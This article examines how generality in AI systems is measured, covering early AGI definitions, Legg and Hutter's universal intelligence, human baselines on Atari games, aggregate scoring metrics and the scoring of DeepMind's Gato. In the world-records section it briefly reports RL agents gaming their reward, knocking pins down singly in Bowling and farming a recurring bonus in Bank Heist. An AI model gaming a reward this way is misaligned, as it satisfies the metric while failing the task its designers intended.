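# Subhuman AGI: classifying generalist AI systems by comparison with specialists and humans

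## What must be chosen before a system can be called general

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do a wide range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be and how well the system must perform. "Subhuman AGI" means a system that has this breadth but performs below human level. Some researchers applied the term to Gato, an agent that the AI company DeepMind presented in May 2022, because its single neural network reached half of an expert's score on most of about 600 tasks. Whether the term makes sense depends on whether a system can be general and yet worse than people at most things.

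A system can be general and still subhuman if breadth and level are separate properties. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), treats the level of intelligence as independent of generality and gives two examples. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate, but users could give them almost any kind of request.

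Researchers can also measure capability and generality separately. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) plots how often an agent succeeds against the difficulty of the task. The area under the curve is the agent's capability. Generality depends on the curve's shape, and is highest when the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. An assistant that could do all kinds of simple tasks but nothing harder would therefore be highly general but not very capable. On one test of letter-series problems, a human subject had higher generality but lower capability than a computer program. The method requires a scale of difficulty, which researchers can base on features of the tasks or on how other agents performed on them, and these two scales may disagree.

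### The term and its early definitions

*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Mark Gubrud, 1997) used the term "artificial general intelligence" in discussing future arms races. It meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations".

The term spread from a separate coinage. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI under the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* dates this to "2002 or so". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, gives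 the year as 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper.

The preface to Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* defines the term, "loosely speaking", as systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when they were built. The contrast was with "narrow AI", meaning programs for one specialised area such as chess or medical diagnosis. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel granted that some narrow programs are extremely successful.

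None of these definitions sets a numerical bar. Gubrud's comes closest because it specifies a reference (the human brain) and a field of use, but it does not specify how many phases of an operation a system must handle or how well. The definition in the preface does not mention human level. Voss's *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002) extended the concept to "lower-level animal-like ability" and placed generality on a continuum from hard-coded responses, through the flexibility of a dog, to human learning. On that view, the term "subhuman AGI" is not contradictory. Goertzel likewise separated the generality of an intelligence from its degree, and wrote that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general.

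The vagueness was partly deliberate. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later volume on the field's foundations, treated the precise definition of AGI as part of what the field studies. But Waser complained in *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that the term had no consensus definition, although everyone believed they would recognise AGI when it appeared, and that the lack of one hampered evaluation.

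### Four choices

Anyone turning such a description into a test must choose four things. The task set is the tasks used to judge the system. The baseline is the performer whose score the system's score is compared with, such as a specialist program, an average person or a professional. The bar is the share of the baseline's score, or the percentile, that counts as success. The counting rule combines the results on individual tasks into one verdict.

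Burnell and colleagues make all four choices openly. They propose tasks covering ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, and compare the system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. One possible bar is the median of that sample. They keep a separate result for each faculty, and consider it a significant weakness if a system falls below the median on even one.

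Raw scores on different tasks come in different units, so testers usually rescale them first. The common formula for a normalised score is:

normalised score = (system − random) / (baseline − random)

All three terms are raw scores on the same task, and "random" is the score of a player who acts at random. Suppose random play earns 200 points in a video game, a practised player earns 1,200 and the system earns 700. The normalised score is (700 − 200) / (1,200 − 200), which is 0.5, or 50%. Dividing 700 by 1,200 would give 58%, because it would include points that anyone gets by pressing buttons blindly. The score depends heavily on which player the system is compared with. If a specialist program that earns 5,200 points replaces the practised player, the system's score falls to 10%. The scale has no upper limit, and a system that does worse than chance gets a negative score.

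The counting rule can matter just as much. The table below gives invented normalised percentage scores for three systems on five tasks. A pass is a score of at least 50%.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Passes | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 55 | 70 | 65 | 0 | **4** | 50 | 0 |
| B | 400 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 1 | **100** | 10 |
| C | 45 | 40 | 48 | 45 | 42 | 0 | 44 | **40** |

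System A passes the most tasks, although it does no better than chance on the fifth. System B has the highest mean but scores less than half the baseline on four of the five tasks, so a reader who saw only the mean would wrongly think it equal to the baseline. System C has the highest minimum score but passes no tasks.

Small changes to the other choices reorder the systems again. If the pass mark is 40% instead of 50%, C passes all five tasks and A still passes four. If the tester caps every score at 100%, so that a very high score on one task cannot make up for failure on others, B's mean drops from 100% to 40%, the lowest of the three. If the tester leaves out the fifth task, A has the best minimum as well as the most passes.

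A further difficulty with the mean, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out, is that 75% on one task may not be worth the same as 75% on another. In their example, two agents have the same average, 0.625, over six tasks. The first scores something on every task, while the second fails two of them completely, so the first looks more general. But sorting the individual questions by difficulty makes the second look more general. It consistently answers the easy questions correctly and fails mainly on hard ones, whereas the first is inconsistent at every level of difficulty and gets every question in one subject area wrong.

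### Why no task set is neutral

A tester has to choose which tasks to include, because no finite list can cover everything. That choice also determines how much each activity counts. If a tester splits one game into ten levels and counts each level as a task, that game gets ten times the weight of a game counted as one task.

A test that gives equal weight to every possible problem also fails, because every system would tie. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet on the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that any two optimisation algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. To separate systems, somebody must decide which problems count for more.

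The best-known attempt to decide this on principle is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Legg and Marcus Hutter started from an informal definition, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a coin-guessing game, chess or a maze. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could in principle calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes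 it. The result, Υ (capital upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a million times as much as one that takes 30. Legg and Hutter justified this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They noted that intelligence tests already rely on it. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, even though a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

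Of the four choices, the formula fixes the task set (all of E) and the counting rule (a weighted sum), but it needs no baseline and sets no bar. Specialists can score low on it. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, collects high rewards in one rather complex environment and very little elsewhere. Legg and Hutter therefore ranked it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward and usually repeats the best one. That program would play chess very badly, but it would pick up simple regularities in almost any environment.

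Nobody can calculate Υ, because the sum runs over infinitely many environments and K is not computable, since no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given result. Legg and Hutter said they were offering a definition and not a test. They suggested estimating Υ by generating random programs as environments and running the agent in a sample of them. Legg and Veness tried to approximate the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and described building a practical test from it as "not straightforward".

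The weights raise a harder problem, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Here, that language is set by a "reference machine", an idealised general-purpose computer that the tester has to pick. Suppose chess takes 500 bits to describe on one machine. Another machine could have a built-in instruction for chess, so that 5 bits suffice, and the weight of chess would rise from 2^(−500) to 1/32. Any such machine can simulate any other using a translation program, which limits how far the weights can move, but the limit is loose. A translator only 100 bits long allows a weight to change by a factor of 2^100. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

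Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be when the choice of reference machine is unrestricted. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to get the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They imagined an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever, then gave that environment almost all the weight. AIXI's score falls to nearly zero, while agents that start differently score nearly 1. They used a related construction to show that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can get arbitrarily close to the top score with a suitable choice of machine. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

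That verdict is a little strong, since Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural and nobody would pick one in good faith. But excluding them requires a criterion for what makes a machine natural, and they report that the search for one has failed. If we instead require the machine to have a short translator to some standard machine, we still have to choose the standard machine.

Other objections concern the preference for simplicity itself. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, pointed out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost entirely determine an agent's score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. A user who cares about complicated environments,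 such as hospitals or law courts, has reason to agree.

### Humans as the reference

Most testers assume that people are generally intelligent, so they use the things people do as the task set and people's scores as the baseline. Yampolskiy disputes this assumption in his paper. He holds that an agent is general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, so a single task that some machine can learn and no human can would show that humans are not general. His candidates include estimating a person's face from their speech, recovering a password from the sound of typing, and telling from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. He also repeats a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon rearranges the million or so fibres of a baby's optic nerve in a fixed but random order. The brain would never learn to see as well as it normally does,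 although the eye would be sending the same information.

Yampolskiy mostly asserts that people could not learn these tasks, which is not obvious for some of them, such as the typing sounds. He does suggest checking by estimating how long an average person would need to learn a task, and ruling it out if the answer exceeds 120 years.

The argument resumed in December 2025, when Yann LeCun claimed that human generality is an illusion and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder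 and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, answered that under real limits of time, memory and attention, people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The second position is more useful for testing, since a test measures what a system does within limits, not what its architecture would allow with unlimited time. It also affects how to interpret a human baseline. Goldfeder and colleagues observe that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is poor at chess by the standard of programs that are not hard to write. Human walking, which evolution has honed, is far harder for machines to match. A score of 100% of human level is therefore a much higher standard for machines in walking than in chess.

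The choice of which humans to use as the baseline also matters. Yampolskiy imagines a company that unveils a "human-level" AI that cannot multiply 317 by 913. The company explains that most people cannot do it either. The system meets the standard if the baseline is an average person working without paper, but not if it is a trained mental calculator.

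## Atari games and the human-normalised score

In the 2010s, games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977, became a standard test of whether one learning method could handle many tasks. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that lets a program play dozens of these games through a single interface. The program receives the screen image, picks one of 18 joystick actions, and gets the change in the game's score as its reward. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward.

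Bellemare and colleagues argued that a few test problems cannot measure general competency. They chose commercial games because the games were varied, resembled situations an agent might face in practice, and came from an independent party, so researchers could not build in their own biases.

As a safeguard, they also proposed that researchers adjust a method on a few training games and then run it, ideally once, on games not used for the adjustment. In their own trial, they used five training games and drew 50 test games at random from 123 eligible ones. One method, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the training games but far worse on the test games.

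Their human baseline was the average score, over five attempts at each selected game, of a beginner who had never played Atari games. They offered it only as a rough guide, warning that people often play without trying to maximise their score and that people bring knowledge to a game that a program lacks.

### DQN and the 75% bar

In 2015 DeepMind presented the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns from the screen's pixels and the score to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. DeepMind tested it on 49 games and used a professional games tester, instead of a beginner, as the human baseline. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes each, with the sound off and no pausing, saving or reloading. For each game, DeepMind set the tester's average score to 100% on the normalised scale and the score from random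 play to 0%.

DeepMind counted DQN as playing a game at human level if its normalised score was at least 75%, and DQN met this threshold in 29 of the 49 games. DeepMind used 75% as a working definition of "broadly comparable" performance and gave no derivation for it. A threshold of 80% would have reduced the count to 26, because DQN scored between 76% and 80% on Ice Hockey, Q\*bert and H.E.R.O.

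Switching the human reference from a beginner to a professional tester mattered far more than the exact threshold. In Seaquest, a submarine game, random play averaged 108 points, Bellemare and colleagues' beginner 156, and their best learning program 665. The program's score is about 1,160% on the beginner's scale. The professional tester scored about 42,055 in the same game, and on the tester's scale the program's score is 1.3%.

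Researchers still use the tester's scores, but they disagree about what kind of player the scores represent. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) calls them professional, while *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) equates a normalised score of 1 with average human performance. A second set of "human" scores, mostly lower, is also in use. The usual table gives 7,128 points for the game Alien, but *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists 6,371. An agent with 6,500 points would be at 91% of human level by the first table and 102% by the second.

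### One method is not one agent

DeepMind based its claim to generality on using the same algorithm, network design and settings for all 49 games. But it trained a new network from scratch for each game, which produced 49 specialists. The network that mastered Breakout had learned nothing about Pong. A generalist agent, by contrast, is one trained system that uses a single set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on many different tasks. Gato was such an agent, and its tasks included Atari games.

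DQN's 29 passes therefore show that a learning method worked on 29 games without anyone redesigning it. They are not evidence that a single program can play all 29, or that learning one game helps with the next. Total training time also grows with every game added. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) estimate that training takes about a week per game on one graphics processor, or more than a year for 61 games.

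### Agent57 and the worst games

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first reinforcement learning method to outscore the tester on all 57 games in the set that had become standard. This method, too, trains a separate agent for each game, although its name suggests a single agent.

Earlier methods had failed on a few games for two main reasons. In some, such as Montezuma's Revenge (which forecasters later made part of a test for AGI), a player may need hundreds of correct actions before earning any points, so a program that explores at random never finds out what to do. In others, the reward comes long after the actions that caused it. The clearest case is Skiing, where the player must pass through gates on the way downhill. Each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the game shows the result only at the end.

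Agent57 deals with both problems by learning 32 ways of playing each game. They differ in how much they value distant rewards and how strongly they seek unfamiliar situations, for which the program gives itself a bonus. A controller tries them and shifts towards those that earn the most points in that game. A single fixed setting could not suit every game. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that weighting distant rewards heavily let an older method beat the tester at Skiing, but made learning very unstable across the full set.

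Agent57 outscored the human tester on 51 games within 5 billion frames of training, but needed 78 billion for Skiing. At the console's 60 frames per second, 78 billion frames is about 41 years of continuous play, whereas the tester practised for two hours.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also argued for judging generality by an agent's worst games. They used a capped score, which counts anything above 100% as 100% and anything below zero as zero. The results for Agent57 and for MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans ahead using a model it has learned, show why the choice matters:

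| Measure over 57 games | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Games above the tester | **57** | 51 |
| Mean | 4,766% | **5,662%** |
| Median | 1,933% | **2,382%** |
| Mean of capped scores | **100%** | 89.9% |
| 5th percentile | **117%** | 0.03% |

MuZero has a higher mean and median score than Agent57. Its score of 27,469% on the shooting game Beam Rider alone adds about 480 percentage points to its mean, but on Venture it did no better than random play. If generality means having no complete failures, Agent57 is the more general method.

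Agent57's final scores are slightly inflated because each is the highest average it reached on a game at any point in training, rather than its average at the end. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues followed earlier practice in this, and scored the methods they ran themselves the same way.

### World records as the baseline

Seven months before Agent57, Toromanoff and colleagues criticised the human baseline. They observed that programs had faced top human players in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II, whereas claims of "superhuman" performance in Atari games rested on a baseline far below the best human play. They collected world records for 58 games from the website Twin Galaxies and converted them to human-normalised scores. The median record was about 4,400%, and the mean was 99,300%.

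They then redefined 100% as the record score for each game. Rainbow, a leading method that combined six improvements to DQN, had a median score of about 200% on the tester's scale. On the record scale, its originally published results had a median of 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games.

In Space Invaders, random play earns 136 points, the tester 1,669 and the record holder 621,535. Toromanoff and colleagues' agent, Rainbow-IQN, earned 7,385, well above the tester's score but far below the record.

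- Against the tester: (7,385 − 136) / (1,669 − 136) = 4.73, or 473%.
- Against the record: (7,385 − 136) / (621,535 − 136) = 0.012, or 1.2%.

When ten copies of the agent gathered experience at once, the score rose to 24,183, which is 1,569% on the first scale and 3.9% on the second.

The gap between the two baselines varies by game. The tester covered only 0.25% of the distance from random play to the record in Space Invaders, but 92% in Skiing. An agent could therefore score "above human level" in Space Invaders while playing far below the record, but needed close to perfect play to do so in Skiing. This helps to explain why Skiing was the last game in which Agent57 passed the human score.

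Toromanoff and colleagues also changed the test conditions. They removed the time limit, because evaluators had usually stopped a game after 5 or 30 minutes, while record holders had played for hours. They also followed a recommendation in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a review of how researchers used the games, and made the console repeat the previous action at random a quarter of the time. Without this randomness, the games are fully predictable, and a program can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. Under the full set of rules, Rainbow's median was 2.8% and Rainbow-IQN's was 3.1%.

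Some of the gap came from how the agents learned. Training treated every reward above one point as one point, so in Bowling the agent avoided strikes and knocked the pins down one by one. In Bank Heist it found a bonus that kept reappearing and collected it until time ran out, without reaching a good score.

World records are a harsh baseline, though, because a record is the best game anyone has reported, often after long specialisation, while the agent's score is an average over 100 consecutive games. Some records also measure stamina. On three games, Rainbow-IQN was still scoring after 100 hours. Toromanoff and colleagues had to estimate a few records from other figures, such as the distance travelled. Their scale is a good guide to how much an agent called "superhuman" could still improve, but not to ordinary human ability, since few people would reach 10% on it in most games.

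### Means, medians and the middle half

The remaining choice is how to combine scores across games. A few games can dominate the mean, because it gives more weight to games in which the human tester scored only slightly higher than random play. In the usual table, the tester scored 30.5 in Breakout and random play scored 1.7, so an agent's normalised score rises by 100 percentage points for about every 29 points it earns. In Private Eye, the same rise takes about 69,500 points.

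Many researchers reported the median instead, which one extreme game cannot distort. But Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, pointed out that an agent can score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. They proposed two alternatives.

- The interquartile mean pools the scores from all games and training runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest.
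- The optimality gap measures how far the scores fall short of a target, usually 100%, on average. Scores above the target count as no shortfall.

Suppose an agent has normalised scores of 0, 0, 0, 90, 110, 120, 150 and 4,000% on eight games. An improved version scores 80% on each of the three games where the first scored 0%, and the same as the first on the other five.

| Version | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap (lower is better) |
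|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 559% | 100% | 80% | 39 points |
| Improved | 589% | 100% | 100% | 9 points |

The improvement does not change the median and barely changes the mean. It shows most clearly in the optimality gap, which is similar to Agent57's capped score. If the target is 100% and no scores are negative, the gap equals 100% minus the capped mean.

The interquartile mean is limited as a measure of generality because it discards the worst quarter of the results. An agent could score zero on 14 of 57 games without any of those zeros entering the average. The measure would also exclude all six games on which MuZero failed to beat the tester. Agarwal and colleagues designed it to compare methods reliably from a few training runs, and it does that well, but it doesn't show whether an agent has serious gaps. They also recommended reporting the optimality gap and a curve showing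 what fraction of runs exceeds each score.

The rankings change with the measure. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined well-known methods and found that newer ones usually improved on the median and interquartile mean but seemed to do worse on games where they scored below human level.

Chance also made comparisons unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues trained five methods 100 times each on 26 games, and drew smaller samples from the results to imitate the 3 to 10 runs that most researchers could manage. The median varied so much between samples that a dependable comparison needed 50 to 100 runs. They also found that reporting the best score during training, instead of the score at the end, could make more difference than the choice of method.

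### Faster learning and the position in 2026

Later work improved on Agent57's speed and scores. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) beat the tester on all 57 games within 390 million frames per game, about 75 days of play. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) aimed at the world records. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its method averages 11,236% on the tester's scale and 76.67% on the record scale, where no agent had passed an average of 80%. The method reaches only 22% of the tester's level on Private Eye and 3% on Pitfall!, so judged by its worst game, it is less general than Agent57.

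Other researchers fixed the amount of practice instead. The Atari 100K benchmark gives a method 400,000 frames on each of 26 games, which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) converts to 1.85 hours, close to the tester's practice time. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists a mean of 125% for DreamerV3, a method that learns partly by practising inside its own model of the game. This mean does not indicate human-level play on every game, because the individual scores are very uneven, working out at about 680% for Boxing, 13% for Alien and 5% for Amidar. The 26 games also do not include Skiing, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! or Venture. Kapturowski and colleagues objected that limiting practice this much encourages researchers to concentrate on games that are easy to explore.

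Researchers still use the games in 2026, mainly to compare learning methods, and reporting has improved. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) gives the median, mean, interquartile mean and optimality gap together. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still follows the older practice of calling any score above the human reference superhuman. *Physical Atari* (2026) has robots play the games and learn in real time.

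*AtariBench* (2026) evaluates single agents rather than methods. It tests vision-language models, general systems that take in both images and text, on 20 games. On 16 of these, it also compares them with specialist agents trained on that game, and the specialists came first on 14. The test does not cover the long-delayed rewards that earlier methods struggled with, because the specialists' runs lasted 30 seconds and the selection favoured games that a player can interpret over a short period.

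## How DeepMind's Gato was scored against specialist agents

The DQN and Agent57 learning methods produced a new specialist for each game. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, a single network trained on Atari games, simulated robots, 3D mazes, web pages, captioned photographs and a physical robot arm, with the same weights used for all of them. The paper reported that Gato performed "over 450 out of 604 tasks at over a 50% expert score threshold". This result compares Gato with an expert on each task and counts the tasks on which it passed the 50% threshold.

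### How Gato works

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer takes a sequence of units called tokens and predicts the next one. Reed and colleagues converted every kind of data into tokens so that one network could learn from all of it:

- Text becomes word fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000, each with its own number.
- An image becomes a row of squares, each 16 by 16 pixels, and each square takes up one place in the sequence.
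- A button press becomes a whole number from 0 to 1,023.
- A continuous value, such as a joint angle or a motor command, is scaled to lie between −1 and 1. That range has 1,024 equal steps, numbered from 32,000 upwards. A motor command of 0.3 falls in step 665 (counting from zero), so it becomes token 32,665.

For each moment of a game or robot task, the sequence contains the tokens for the agent's observation, then a separator, then the tokens for its action. An episode, such as one round of a game, is a series of these moments.

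During training, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. The quantity it minimises is:

loss = − Σ m(l) × log p(token l | all earlier tokens), summed over every position l in the sequence

The factor m(l) is 1 if the token is text or part of an action, and 0 if it is an image or another observation. Gato is therefore trained to predict text and actions, but not images or other observations.

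Gato learned by imitation rather than by trial and error. DeepMind recorded episodes from expert agents, mostly reinforcement learning programs, that had already learned the tasks. Reed and colleagues kept the episodes whose return, or total reward, was at least 80% of the expert's typical best, and Gato learned to reproduce the actions in them. It received no reward, although Reed and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning could in principle train the same network.

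Gato has about 1.2 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in 24 layers. Reed and colleagues kept it this small so it could control a robot in real time. Training took about four days on 256 of Google's AI chips and covered about 524 billion tokens. About 85% of the training mix came from control tasks, in which an agent acts in a game, a simulation or the physical world. The rest was text and images.

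Many tasks share the same controls and look alike, so Gato needs some sign of which one to perform. In training, a quarter of the sequences began with an excerpt from another episode of the same task. In tests, Reed and colleagues supplied a recording of a successful demonstration as the prompt, and Gato then ran in a loop:

1. The software converts the first 1,024 tokens of the demonstration into the start of the sequence.
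2. It adds the first observation from the game or robot.
3. Gato chooses an action, one token at a time.
4. The software turns those tokens back into a button press or motor command and carries it out.
5. The new observation joins the sequence, and the loop returns to step 3.

Gato's context, the stretch of sequence it can use at once, is 1,024 tokens. In the block-stacking task described below, two camera images of 128 by 128 pixels take up 128 tokens at every step. The context therefore holds fewer than eight steps, or less than 0.4 seconds at the robot's 20 steps per second. Reed and colleagues added a mechanism at test time that carries over some information from earlier stretches, but demonstrations still had to be very short. They also found in preliminary experiments that changing the structure of the prompt made little difference to performance.

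### How the score works

To set 100% for a task, Reed and colleagues looked for the expert's best sustained performance. They took the recorded episodes in order, averaged the return over every run of W consecutive episodes, and used the highest average:

expert return = max over j of (R_j + R_(j+1) + … + R_(j+W−1)) / W

Here R_j is the return from episode j. Averaging over a long window prevents one lucky episode from setting the standard, and taking the maximum prevents a later slump in the expert's play from lowering it. The text defines W as 10% of the episodes or at least 1,000, but the formula takes the smaller of those two numbers. For an Atari game with 20,000 recorded episodes, the window would be 2,000 episodes according to the text and 1,000 according to the formula. A longer window would tend to lower the expert return slightly and so raise Gato's percentage slightly.

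Random play set 0%, so the scale works like the human-normalised score, with a program in place of the human. Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task and averaged the results. On a task that can only be passed or failed, an agent with a true success rate of 50% could easily score about 43% or 57% in 50 attempts. Tasks near the threshold could therefore fall on either side by chance, but this is unlikely to change a count of hundreds by much.

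An agent could lose to the expert in every one of the 50 runs and still score 50%, so the score does not mean that Gato beats the expert half the time. Malay Mail (2022) made that mistake when it reported that on 450 tasks Gato "outperforms an expert in more than half of cases".

The 50% threshold is also low compared with the episodes Gato was trained to imitate, which had returns of at least 80% of the expert return. On a task where random play earns almost nothing, a faithful copy of even the weakest of those episodes would score about 80%, so a score just above 50% means that Gato performed much worse than its training examples.

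Reed and colleagues gave no reason for choosing a 50% threshold. Their chart shows the number of tasks Gato passed at every threshold, so readers can choose a different one, and the choice matters a great deal for some groups of tasks. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or hammering a nail, Gato scored above 50% on 44 of 45 tasks and above 80% on 35, but above 90% on only three. The choice mattered less in the DeepMind Control Suite, where the agent moves simulated bodies. Gato scored above 50% on 21 of 30 tasks there and above 80% on 18.

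### What the 604 tasks were

The paper's dataset table lists 596 control tasks and eight collections of text or images, 604 in total. Only the control tasks could be scored against an expert. A collection of web pages, for example, has no expert or random player to compare Gato with. One control task uses a physical robot, and Reed and colleagues reported that result separately.

That leaves 595 simulated tasks. Using 604 as the total slightly understates Gato's pass rate, since 450 is 74.5% of 604 but 75.6% of 595. It also makes the test appear broader than it was, because none of the counted tasks tested language. Reed and colleagues instead showed samples of Gato's writing and captions, and described these abilities as "rudimentary". They selected the dialogues by hand and noted that the replies were often superficial or wrong. Malay Mail reported that Gato named Marseille as the capital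 of France in one conversation.

Two families of tasks make up 61% of the control tasks. DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments, supplies 254, and variants of the DeepMind Control Suite supply 110.

The 110 Control Suite tasks come from about 30 originals. The agent receives exact measurements, such as positions and speeds, in 30 tasks and camera images in 28. The other 52 have altered physics, half with small changes to properties such as joint stiffness and body density and half with large ones. Making one body balance or run can therefore count as up to four tasks. Another group, Modular RL, has 38 tasks made by removing different limbs from three simulated bodies.

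Most of the DeepMind Lab tasks are levels that DeepMind designed by hand to test different skills, such as climbing stairs or using a particular tool. Within each of these levels, however, the map hardly changes between episodes. The main differences are cosmetic, such as wall colours and lighting, so an agent could do well by remembering a route.

Counting passes gives DeepMind Lab five times the weight of the 51 standard Atari games, although the two groups had almost equal shares of Gato's training (9.35% and 9.5%). When Reed and colleagues compared networks of different sizes, they instead averaged the scores within each group of tasks and then averaged the groups, so a group with one task counted as much as a group with 254.

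The table below gives Gato's average score in each of the 12 task groups for which Reed and colleagues published one. These groups contain 542 tasks. They published no average for the 52 Control Suite tasks with altered physics, a simulated playroom or the physical robot.

| Group | Tasks | Source of the expert score | Gato's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 46 | Hand-built program with extra information | 93.2% |
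| DeepMind Lab | 254 | One agent trained on 18 levels | 91.4% |
| Meta-World | 45 | Agent with access to the simulator's internal state | 87.0% |
| Manipulation Playground | 4 | Agent trained on human demonstrations | 83.8% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 1 | Reinforcement learning agent | 68.0% |
| Control Suite, from measurements | 30 | Reinforcement learning agents | 63.6% |
| Modular RL | 38 | One agent for each body | 62.9% |
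| Procgen (arcade-style games) | 16 | One agent for each game | 60.8% |
| Block stacking, simulated | 1 | Agent trained on many block shapes | 58.0% |
| Atari, extra set | 28 | One agent for each game | 57.8% |
| Atari, standard set | 51 | One agent for each game | 30.9% |
| Control Suite, from images | 28 | Reinforcement learning agents | 26.3% |

Gato's mean over these 542 tasks is about 76% if every task counts equally and about 65% if every group counts equally. Leaving out DeepMind Lab and counting the remaining tasks equally gives 62%.

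Gato's count doesn't depend entirely on DeepMind Lab, though. Even if Gato passed all 254 of those tasks, it must have passed at least 197 (58%) of the other 341 simulated tasks to exceed 450. Each DeepMind Lab task it failed would raise that minimum by one.

Gato's weakest group of tasks was the Control Suite from images, where it averaged 26.3%, compared with 63.6% on largely the same tasks from exact measurements. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because different types of agent set the expert scores, but a gap this large suggests that Gato had trouble controlling a body from images.

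Gato also trained on every task counted, so the 450 passes are evidence that one network can have many skills at once. They don't measure how well it would do on a task it had not practised.

### Who the experts were

On DeepMind Lab, the largest group of tasks, Gato was scored against a single agent, so Reed and colleagues' description of 100% as the score of "the per-task expert" is wrong for those tasks. DeepMind trained that agent on 18 levels together, then recorded it on those 18 and on 237 others. The first version of the paper, as quoted in the LessWrong forum discussion *A Generalist Agent: New DeepMind Publication*, specified that the agent ran on all 255 levels "without further training". Gato used 254 of them.

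On at least 236 tasks, about 40% of all the control tasks, the "expert" that set the standard had never trained on the level being scored, while Gato had trained on recordings from all of those levels. Gato's 91.4% shows that it copied the expert well, but Reed and colleagues gave no human or specialist scores for these levels, so it is unclear how well either of them played.

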